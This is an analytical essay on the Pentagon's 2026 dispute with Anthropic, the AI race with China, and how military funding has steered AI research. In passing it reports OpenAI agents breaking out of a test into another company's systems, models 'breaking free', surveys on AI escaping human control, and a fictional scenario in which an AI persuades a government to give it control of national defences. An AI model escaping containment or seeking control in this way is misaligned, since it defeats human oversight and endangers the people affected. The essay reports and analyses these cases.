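The Pentagon's technical argument was weaker. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first. The government then dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Its lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware,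 according to the Associated Press report *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). But every large model is opaque, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

The Pentagon's argument that it can't reliably inspect the software it buys also seems inconsistent with the 30-day deadline for fielding new models in Hegseth's January memo. A ministry trying to calm the public about military AI would be unlikely to tell a federal judge this, so the Pentagon's lawyers evidently cared more about winning the case than about reassuring the public.

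### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough. Language models sometimes misjudge a situation or do something their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Somebody can correct such a mistake in an office, but an autonomous weapon may kill a civilian before anyone notices the error. He told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise.

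Amodei objected that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. AI can combine scattered information about people on a scale that legislators didn't foresee, so a use may be legal only because nobody has thought to ban it. An "any lawful use" clause gives no protection against such uses.

A Pentagon official could answer that testing weapons is the Pentagon's job, and that a weapon running on an unreliable model should fail the reviews under Directive 3000.09. That answer is good only if the reviews take place, and the Pentagon's record on reviews gave Anthropic some reason to want the limit in its contract as well.

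Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. It sells itself as the careful AI company, and it told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Engineers and some customers choose AI companies partly on such grounds. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations "for Anthropic's own public relations". The dispute did bring it favourable attention. In Change Research's poll, more American voters sided with Anthropic than with Hegseth.

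On the other hand, the refusal was expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight, because her injunction had suspended the measures by then. A company that wanted only good publicity could have got it more cheaply, though Anthropic may not have expected Hegseth to carry out his threat.

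### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. An OpenAI employee describes the agreement in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post of personal views on the blog Windows on Theory. According to the post, OpenAI and the Pentagon share an understanding that nobody will use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans, including through data the government buys from companies. The contract also bars using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI may add its own safety software and station engineers with the customer, and for now it won't work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency.

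These limits cover the same two uses over which Anthropic lost its business. OpenAI's wording may be weaker. Hegseth had demanded the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI's probably contains it, and the limits may do little more than restate existing law. This is hard to check because OpenAI has published only excerpts. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer. If the limits do bind the Pentagon, its quarrel with Anthropic can't have been simply about having limits.

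The employee wished the deal had come about in different circumstances and thought it was too soon to declare victory. They believed people were paying too much attention to the contract's wording and too little to whether OpenAI could build safeguards and monitoring that worked. They also called the possible designation of Anthropic "terrible".

The employee doubts that the ban on autonomous weapons restricts the Pentagon much. A drone that chooses its own targets is mainly useful when the enemy jams its radio link, so its software has to run on board. OpenAI's large models run in distant data centres, and the same argument would apply to Claude. If so, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over something that neither could have done soon. They may have cared more about who decides how the military uses Claude, or about surveillance, for which large models are well suited.

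Other OpenAI employees were less accepting. Some signed the joint letter with Google staff, some joined the court brief supporting Anthropic, and staff protests helped prompt the chief executive's apology for the deal. All of these people chose to speak, so their views are weak evidence of what most OpenAI staff thought.

### Choosing a supplier or punishing a critic?

A customer can refuse to buy for almost any reason, and even Lin's March injunction (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. An ordinary purchasing decision explains some of the government's measures much better than others.

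| Measure | Does ordinary choice of supplier explain it? |
| --- | --- |
| Ending Anthropic's contract | Yes |
| Keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon | Partly: the courts disagree on whether there was a real risk |
| Banning Claude in every federal agency | Hardly: the ban reached agencies with no role in national security |
| Forbidding contractors all business with Anthropic | No: the government conceded that no law allowed this |

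Officials' own words suggest a motive for the last two. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". According to Michael's memo, which was supposed to assess a security risk, the risk grew partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Governments rarely put such a reason in writing. Lin concluded that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

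The timing supports her. The Pentagon's records show no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the public dispute, and Michael produced his assessment one business day after Hegseth ordered the result. Three days before that order, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The Pentagon also kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, though it might argue that removing the software suddenly in wartime would have been more dangerous. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

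Other evidence fits the Pentagon's account. The Pentagon had asked for the clause in autumn 2025, before the argument became public. Anthropic had warned about AI for years and still received contracts and clearances. When the D.C. judges declined in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation, they called the company's refusal the "impetus" for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, the majority rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. That finding doesn't fully answer Lin, who was concerned more with Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations than with its views on regulation.

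In the last week of February, Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he made it conditional on the contract. Anthropic could apparently have avoided the threatened action by signing, whatever it had said before. Lin disagreed, because the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract said. But the lawyers seem to have developed this argument for the case, and Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence of what he wanted at the time.

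Most likely the refusal caused the conflict and the publicity made the response harsher. A company that had quietly refused the clause would probably have lost its contract, and Hegseth might still have designated it, since he had threatened to do so to get the clause signed. But the president seems much less likely to have banned that company from the whole government in a furious post. So Anthropic was punished only partly for its warnings, and only after it had refused to sell on the Pentagon's terms. This somewhat supports the prediction that a supplier suffers for warning about military uses of its own product, but it is one case, and whether the supplier suffers seems to depend on whether it acts on the warning.

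### More attention, more cautious suppliers

Trying to punish Anthropic was a poor way to keep the public calm about autonomous weapons, if that was the Pentagon's aim. The OpenAI employee notes that Anthropic's earlier defence contract had attracted little attention. After the president's post, the dispute became national news and the subject of several polls. Both companies published their reasons, and the lawsuit forced the government to release Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei. Much of what outsiders know about how the Pentagon negotiates over AI comes from this dispute.

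The measures may still have silenced people whose views matter more to the Pentagon than the average voter's. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would chill debate among the people best placed to understand the technology. Trade associations reported that contracts had ended and that their members feared similar treatment. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude in its non-military work for the US Food and Drug Administration. CCIA, an industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

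Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and much of it consists of predictions that companies will stay silent, not measurements of whether they do. Such silence would be hard to measure because a company that decides not to object leaves no trace, and one that objects quietly can give another reason for its decision, as Google apparently did when it left the drone swarm contest.

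## When do defence interests encourage fear of AI?

In September 2026, while the D.C. Circuit was still considering Anthropic's case, Emil Michael told a defence industry conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about AI destroying humanity. He was responding to a post by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, which said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Michael blamed "fear of change" and thought the free market and cooperation between companies and government could limit the harm.

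About two weeks later, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. "Unilateral" implies that a rival would stay armed, so the officer was appealing to fear of that rival, whereas Michael had been calming a different fear.

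### The race with China

According to the race argument, AI will decide future wars and China is working hard on it, so the United States has to move faster. An influential official version came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell computing services to the government. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It asked for far more public money for AI research and advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons.

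Defence interests would hope that fear of a rival would bring them more money and prevent a ban, although the commissioners may well have believed what they wrote. By January 2026 the AI race was Pentagon policy, and the Department of War put "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" at the top of Hegseth's AI memo.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a state rushing to build superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If the state kept control, it could overpower its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. Since every government knows this, none should dare to seek dominance. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already describes the situation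 between the leading AI powers.

The argument depends on whether states can detect a rival's project in time, and on whether an attack on a data centre would stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise both problems and recommend more transparency about data centres, clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, and building data centres far from cities.

All three authors had ties to the AI or defence industries. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, and he has advised AI companies. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which sells data and software to the Pentagon, and Schmidt had started a military drone company. In their paper, they call AI-enabled weapons "increasingly essential", which suits the business interests of at least two of them. But they also tell governments that a leading AI company's data centres are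 natural targets for sabotage, which could deter investors.

To show that any of these warnings inflates the threat, a critic would have to show that the danger is smaller than described, which is difficult when it lies in the future. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible "superweapons", such as sensors that reveal every nuclear submarine, but nobody can test these possibilities yet.

Threat inflation can also happen without anyone planning it. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre described VRYAN, a computer system that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to predict an American surprise attack. It relied on reports from KGB agents about things like American blood banks and the movements of senior officials. The agents' superiors judged them on whether they brought in information, so they sent in plenty, much of it bogus.

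An organisation that rewards people for finding threats will probably find too many. But American officials have also underestimated China. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Jim Banks wrote that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "caught much of our national security community by surprise" in 2025.

### Do military budgets show an arms race?

In 2021 Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there was no AI arms race. He used the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which competition between at least two rivals makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. Scharre pointed out that American military spending on AI was a tiny part of the budget. He also argued that AI is a general technology like electricity, not a weapon.

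His criticism applied to people on both sides of the debate. A senior Air Force official had warned of a "digital arms race with China", and AI researchers who opposed autonomous weapons had written in 2015 that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with them.

The American figures have grown since then, though they don't all measure the same thing:

| Date | Amount | Share of the Pentagon's budget | What it covers |
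| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal year 2020 | About $5 billion | 0.7% | AI research and development |
| October 2025 | Not given | About 1% | AI, according to Scharre |
| Fiscal year 2027 (requested) | $54.6 billion | 3.6% | Drones and other unmanned systems |

The last row is the request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which received $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The implied increase of about 24,000% is misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so some of this money was presumably in other accounts before. Many of the drones will also have little AI in them. Only $1 billion of the request was in the Pentagon's base budget, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

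The Pentagon's total request is better evidence of a race. At $1.5 trillion, it is 42% larger than the previous year's budget, an increase far above Wallace's threshold even after inflation. But his definition requires at least two racers, and China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2025. Some of the American increase also has other causes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also the low munitions stocks that this year's military operations exposed. If Congress approves anything like the request, the published figures will show American spending rising sharply while China's grows at roughly its usual rate.

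### What haste does to safety standards

Scharre still warned that countries that believed they were in a race would skip tests, citing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so haste can kill people even when no rival is involved, and fear of a rival adds to the pressure to hurry.

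In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that appeals to an AI race are already lowering standards. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Hiroshima bomb, developed methods during the Cold War for deciding how much risk a society should accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought engineers should estimate risks and, in a democracy, the public and its representatives should decide which to accept.

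Khlaaf and West object that technologists now make this decision too, an objection that rests on Starr's division of labour. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations use the race with China and speculative talk of extinction to justify deploying AI quickly, and also change what "safety" means. Safety engineers call a weapon safe if it doesn't harm people or things it shouldn't, but AI developers often use the word to mean alignment, a different property. A model could do well on the developers' tests without being shown to be safe enough to help aim a missile. Khlaaf and West add that hasty adoption could help China, because an enemy can exploit the flaws.

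One weakness of the comparison with nuclear power is that Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, whereas American nuclear weapons tests in the same period exposed soldiers and civilians to fallout. The Cold War is therefore a poor example of an arms race that left military safety standards intact, but this gives us more reason to share the worry about the current arms race.

Supporters of faster development can reply that rivals' programmes are real. Russia has used the Lancet widely in Ukraine, and an army that spends another year testing a drone may lose soldiers whom the drone could have saved. That is a legitimate concern, and a method like Starr's, which weighs risks against benefits, can take account of it. But knowing that Russia has the Lancet isn't enough to decide how many tests an American drone can safely skip. That decision requires an estimate of how many people each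 choice would kill, and people often use the race argument to avoid making one.

### Warnings from soldiers and officials

Some people with military backgrounds warn about AI on their own side. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, told Rodriguez that he fears a "flash war". Stock-trading programs sometimes react to one another so fast that prices collapse within minutes, and exchanges then halt trading automatically. If armies let machines fight at that speed, a clash could escalate before anyone understood it, and no outside authority could stop the fighting. Scharre expects the shift to such fighting to take decades. Mieke Eoyang, who oversaw cyber policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, also warned about military AI in a 2025 interview with Politico.

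Writers at military colleges have gone further, but they tend to describe advanced AI as something an enemy might get first. Hopkins (2022), an Army major, found in his master's thesis, *Singularity Race*, that superintelligence posed an "extreme risk" to future operations. He studied how an adversary of the United States could use it and illustrated this with a fictional scenario. The thesis gives his own views, not the Army's.

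In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) imagines that in 2030 an American AI persuades the government to give it control of all the country's defences. Within 12 hours a Chinese AI judges this to be a near-certain threat and attacks, and the two systems wreck every advanced technology on Earth. Zweibelson concludes that the "Free World" must both win the race and avoid the dangers that come with winning. It is hard to see how it could do both, since he thinks people would soon be unable to understand or control such an AI, and the disaster in his story happens because two countries raced.

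A survey of 111 people, published on 2 September 2026, suggests that fear of losing control of AI is common among security officials (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Nearly half had served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*).

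- The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.
- One in four saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050.
- Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.
- Even so, respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat, and 72% put it among their top three.

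These figures may be higher than those for security officials in general. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey, and people who are worried about AI are probably more willing to answer over 70 questions about it. "Outside human control" is vague enough that it might mean anything from a stray program copying itself between servers to the end of civilisation, which could explain why the answers vary so much.

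The respondents answered in confidence, so they had little reason to repeat an official position. Eight days after publication, Michael publicly dismissed such fears. The contrast only loosely resembles the predicted gap between private and public assessments, because most respondents were not speaking about Pentagon systems and may never have worked with him.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, co-wrote the foreword. He and his co-author warn that military algorithms fail where data is poor, testing falls short and the stakes are highest. They also think AI companies face more uncertainty about losing control than the companies have publicly admitted. Shanahan had complained in 2019 about "wild stories" concerning Maven, but he evidently objects only to public fears of AI that he considers mistaken.

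Hawkish think tanks have begun to issue similar warnings. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies placed an article in The National Interest, a foreign policy magazine. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) called for stronger federal oversight.

### What Congress asked the Pentagon to study

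In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 and to have it meet at least every three months (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The committee must plan for AI more advanced than any existing system, up to artificial general intelligence. Lawfare notes that the act does not define that term.

The committee's tasks reflect two fears. It must study what adversaries might do with such AI and how to defend against it. It must also propose limits that keep people in charge of decisions "to the extent practical", and assess whether commanders could override the AI. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The law requires only study and planning, and it expires at the end of 2027.

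Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee's priorities before its deadline. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists six priorities, all concerning China. He asks, for example, whether AI that improves itself could give one side a lasting lead, and how the Pentagon would detect secret Chinese data centres. He doesn't ask whether Americans could lose control of their own AI. The law also covers that danger, so the report due in January will show how much attention the Pentagon gave it.

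### Export controls and undisclosed tests

The government has also acted as though advanced AI were dangerous. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. According to an October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, OpenAI also limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request.

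Concern about what the models could do explains both cases better than a grudge against Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, also had to hold back. The Pentagon was mostly not responsible for these decisions, though, and the choice of export controls suggests that officials worried at least as much about who might get the models as about the models escaping control.

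The public has learned little about how officials judge these dangers. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to their best models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures in August, when lawmakers attacked the government's "ad-hoc" strategy. In late September the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an agreement with the industry. The vice president stressed cooperation over regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

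The administration has published neither its most alarming test results, which could frighten people, nor the results of models that passed, which could reassure them. Secrecy is easier to justify for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge than for the basic rules, such as who decides that a model is too dangerous to release.

### Does talk of extinction distract from military AI?

Some critics think fear of superintelligence helps armed forces by drawing attention away from what they are doing now. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that politicians and the press keep asking whether rogue AI will end humanity, while few people ask the Pentagon that question.

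Biddle cites an incident that CNN reported in September. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle thinks this could have led to human extinction. That overstates the danger, since many people would have had to make further bad decisions between boarding a ship and launching nuclear weapons. But the software was under human supervision and still produced a false warning that officers took seriously, as KGB agents had done for VRYAN.

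*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that making extinction a global priority takes effort away from other problems, including military misuse of AI, because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have only so much time. The essay also opposes regulating AI like nuclear technology. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which could benefit if governments drop that idea.

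Michael tried to shut down talk of extinction, which Pentagon officials should welcome if defence interests were using it as a distraction. Such talk could still distract people without anyone intending it, but experiments reported by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025 suggest otherwise. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured individual concern, and newspapers and legislatures may be less able than individuals to deal with several problems at once.

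Concerns about military AI and superintelligence can also support each other. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against both autonomous weapons and uncontrolled superintelligence. Scharre told Rodriguez that keeping people in control of warfare is essential for a safe transition to more powerful AI. But fear of superintelligence doesn't always make people oppose military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend AI-enabled weapons in the same paper that warns about losing control.

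Even Richards and colleagues accept that some rules would reduce both dangers. They give the example of keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, which would protect against a faulty program today and a much more capable one later.

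## How does military money steer AI research?

People who want to know whether a military AI system is dangerous usually ask computer scientists, and many American computer scientists have done their research with Pentagon money. That money could affect public alarm by determining which problems researchers study, and so which dangers anybody finds. It could also make researchers reluctant to criticise their funders. There is much better evidence about what researchers study than about what they hold back.

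### From open-ended grants to military relevance

AI began with both private and military money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field. The Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and is considered by many the first successful AI. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) set up a computing office. The office's grants turned AI from a few small projects into a large field centred on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

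J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the office, thought AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, so his grants had a military purpose from the beginning. But he defined AI so broadly that researchers could mostly study what they liked. One project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. For 10 to 15 years, pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy could regard their laboratories' research as essentially free of immediate applications.

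This changed after 1969. During the Vietnam War many Americans worried that the military dominated university science, and Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to basic research with a "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. The main AI laboratories didn't lose much money, but ARPA's managers now had to justify their grants by military usefulness, and they demanded more reports and more tangible results. Congress later softened and then repealed the rule, but the pressure for applications remained, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*.

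In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, write that DARPA's managers included these applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. Some of the apparent military steering was therefore meant to win support, though about 60% of the money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors.

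The National Research Council's figures show how the programme changed American government funding for AI research:

| | 1984 | 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total federal funding | $106 million | $274 million |
| Share spent on applied research | 58% | 69% |
| Pentagon's share of basic research funding | 73% | 59% |
| Pentagon's share of applied research funding | 92% | 95% |
| Pentagon's share of all funding | 84% | 84% |

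The Pentagon's overall share of government funding for AI research (calculated here from the figures for each agency) stayed the same while total funding grew and shifted towards applications. Civilian agencies nearly tripled their spending on basic AI research, from $12 million to $35 million, but the Pentagon remained almost the only government source of funding for researchers who wanted to build something.

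Some computer scientists opposed the programme publicly. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war, started in 1981 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where people could work on computing without pressure to seek DARPA grants. In 1984 three of the group's leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They argued against letting AI make decisions when a mistake could be devastating. In 2026 Dario Amodei gave the Pentagon much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

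The group had 3,100 members at its peak in the late 1980s, but Strategic Computing had broad support among computer scientists, including other researchers at the Xerox centre. Its supporters thought it could change computer science for generations, and the group feared that change.

### Grants that depend on a score

DARPA also changed how AI researchers judged one another's work. In 1971 it began spending $3 million a year on software that could understand speech, without settling in advance how to test the results. Five years later a system from Carnegie Mellon came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but people argued about the tests and DARPA cancelled the planned second phase. When it returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. Every year, teams from several countries attempted the same tasks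 with the same material, a kind of shared test that researchers call a benchmark.

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Senior academics remembered DARPA's early grants as "patient money" with no required results. One of them blamed Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, for replacing this with a "show me the metrics" attitude. Others attributed the change to earlier managers, which fits better with the speech tests of the 1980s.

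The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether benchmarks had helped. Critics thought DARPA had stopped funding ideas that didn't score well immediately, notably neural networks, which the field neglected until about 2011. If they are right, the Pentagon helped delay a technology it now wants to buy. Others said benchmarks had brought researchers together and exposed methods that were elegant but worked badly. Interviewees also attributed the change to the arrival of statistical methods and to the field becoming too big for everyone to know everyone else's work.

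Benchmarks affect what anyone learns about risk, because a researcher whose next grant depends on a higher score has little reason to study failures that don't affect the score. Research steered by military money can also lead to civilian products. James and Janet Baker worked on statistical speech recognition in DARPA's first speech programme, and in 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, launched a popular dictation program that descended from that work.

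### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

In the 1980s, new procurement rules required agencies to publish a notice before any purchase above $10,000 and wait 30 days for bids. According to the Good Science Project, this slowed DARPA's managers and helped end their informal way of funding research. Outsiders can now see what research the Pentagon wants by reading its published calls for proposals.

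Widder, Gururaja and Suchman studied these calls in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024). (Lucy Suchman also criticised Strategic Computing in 1984.) They started with 46,175 calls from a US government website, of which 9,292 came from the Pentagon. After discarding non-PDF files, which mostly held budgets, templates and the like, they had 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

That is too many to read closely, so the researchers used three tools to find the interesting ones. A search engine let them search by keyword and filter by date and agency. A second program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, which showed which programmes the Pentagon repeats. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes according to which words tend to occur together. The researchers then read selected documents, including those for three long-running basic research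 programmes.

The Pentagon defines basic research as work to increase knowledge "without specific applications" in mind. Many academics who wouldn't work on weapons consider basic research acceptable. But Widder and colleagues found that calls for such research often mention the battlefield. The 2024 call for a prestigious faculty fellowship invites "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs, and one stated aim is to train students for "the defense workforce". An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges requests research on laser sensing that could help with "field artillery targeting".

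Widder and colleagues conclude that the word "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room". That seems right for a scientist who tells a newspaper that her work has nothing to do with weapons when the call for proposals that funded it mentions artillery. It is less clear that the mention of artillery changes her laboratory work, since she might study the same laser in the same way for a civilian agency. Widder and colleagues also think applicants learn to see problems as the Pentagon does because this improves their chances of funding. That is plausible, but the calls can't show whether it happens.

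They also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a funding call praises a method, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. For example, a 2011 call criticised game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, for describing "emotionless geniuses" when armies have to deal with ordinary emotional people.

Officials changed their minds about deep learning without claiming that its main flaw had gone away. In calls for research from 2017 and 2018, they wrote of its "crippling fragility", and several calls forbade it. In 2020 they cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads" as a reason to invest in machine learning, although those cars were still in limited trials. In the same call, they admitted that tiny disturbances easily defeat deep learning, but they now treated this weakness as a reason to fund the technology further.

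However, almost any request for research follows this pattern. A cancer charity, for example, reports that a treatment is promising, admits that it fails in many patients, and asks for money to find out why. Widder and colleagues studied only the Pentagon's calls, so their work cannot show whether the military uses the pattern differently or more often. That would require a comparison with civilian calls from the same years.

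### A camera that understands what it sees

A DARPA call from March 2010, for a programme named Mind's Eye, shows how a military need becomes a research problem. Unlike the calls for basic research, it was openly about military operations. DARPA wanted a "smart camera" for uncrewed ground vehicles that could watch an area and report what was happening there. The small problem was that computer vision relied on statistics from benchmark datasets, and could name objects better than it could understand events. DARPA asked for software that could:

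1. recognise simple actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint or a person leaving a building, after seeing only a few labelled examples
2. apply what it had learned in one scene to another
3. learn what is ordinary in a place and notice what isn't
4. take instructions as text, send alerts, and explain them by showing the relevant piece of video
5. work out what the camera missed (if a man carries a box into a building and comes out without it, the box is still inside)
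6. predict what will happen next

Most of this would interest any vision researcher. A care home could use the first four abilities to notice that a resident has fallen.

In DARPA's example of a prediction, a boy walks towards a soldier with an object in his hands, and the software infers that he will probably hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real war the soldier might shoot the boy. A computer scientist can work for years on making that prediction more accurate without having to consider what the soldier does with it, even though a wrong prediction could get either the boy or the soldier killed.

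DARPA asked for similar software again in September 2022, this time to work alongside a human analyst, so the first programme had evidently left much of the problem unsolved.

Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative rather than comprehensive. They picked out telling examples and didn't count how many of the 7,187 documents resemble them. They studied funding calls, not awards, so they can't say who got the money or what those people built.

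Academic research also influences what the military funds. New methods appeared in the funding calls shortly after they became fashionable in universities, and one recent topic was entirely about generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two neural networks compete. Widder and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which researchers tell the Pentagon what might be possible and it decides what to fund.

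### How much can the Pentagon still steer?

The Pentagon's money matters most in universities. Carnegie Mellon got 42% of its research funding across all fields, not only AI, from the Pentagon, according to a 2023 presentation that Widder and colleagues cite, and only two universities received more military money. A university that lost that much funding would have to close laboratories, so its managers have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon even if no official asks them for anything.

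Carnegie Mellon tries to protect academic freedom by requiring, with some exceptions, that its academic departments be free to publish military-funded work, though separate units of the university may do restricted research. It also distinguishes weapons research from other military research, but defines weapons research narrowly. For example, it has counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university itself put no weapon on it.

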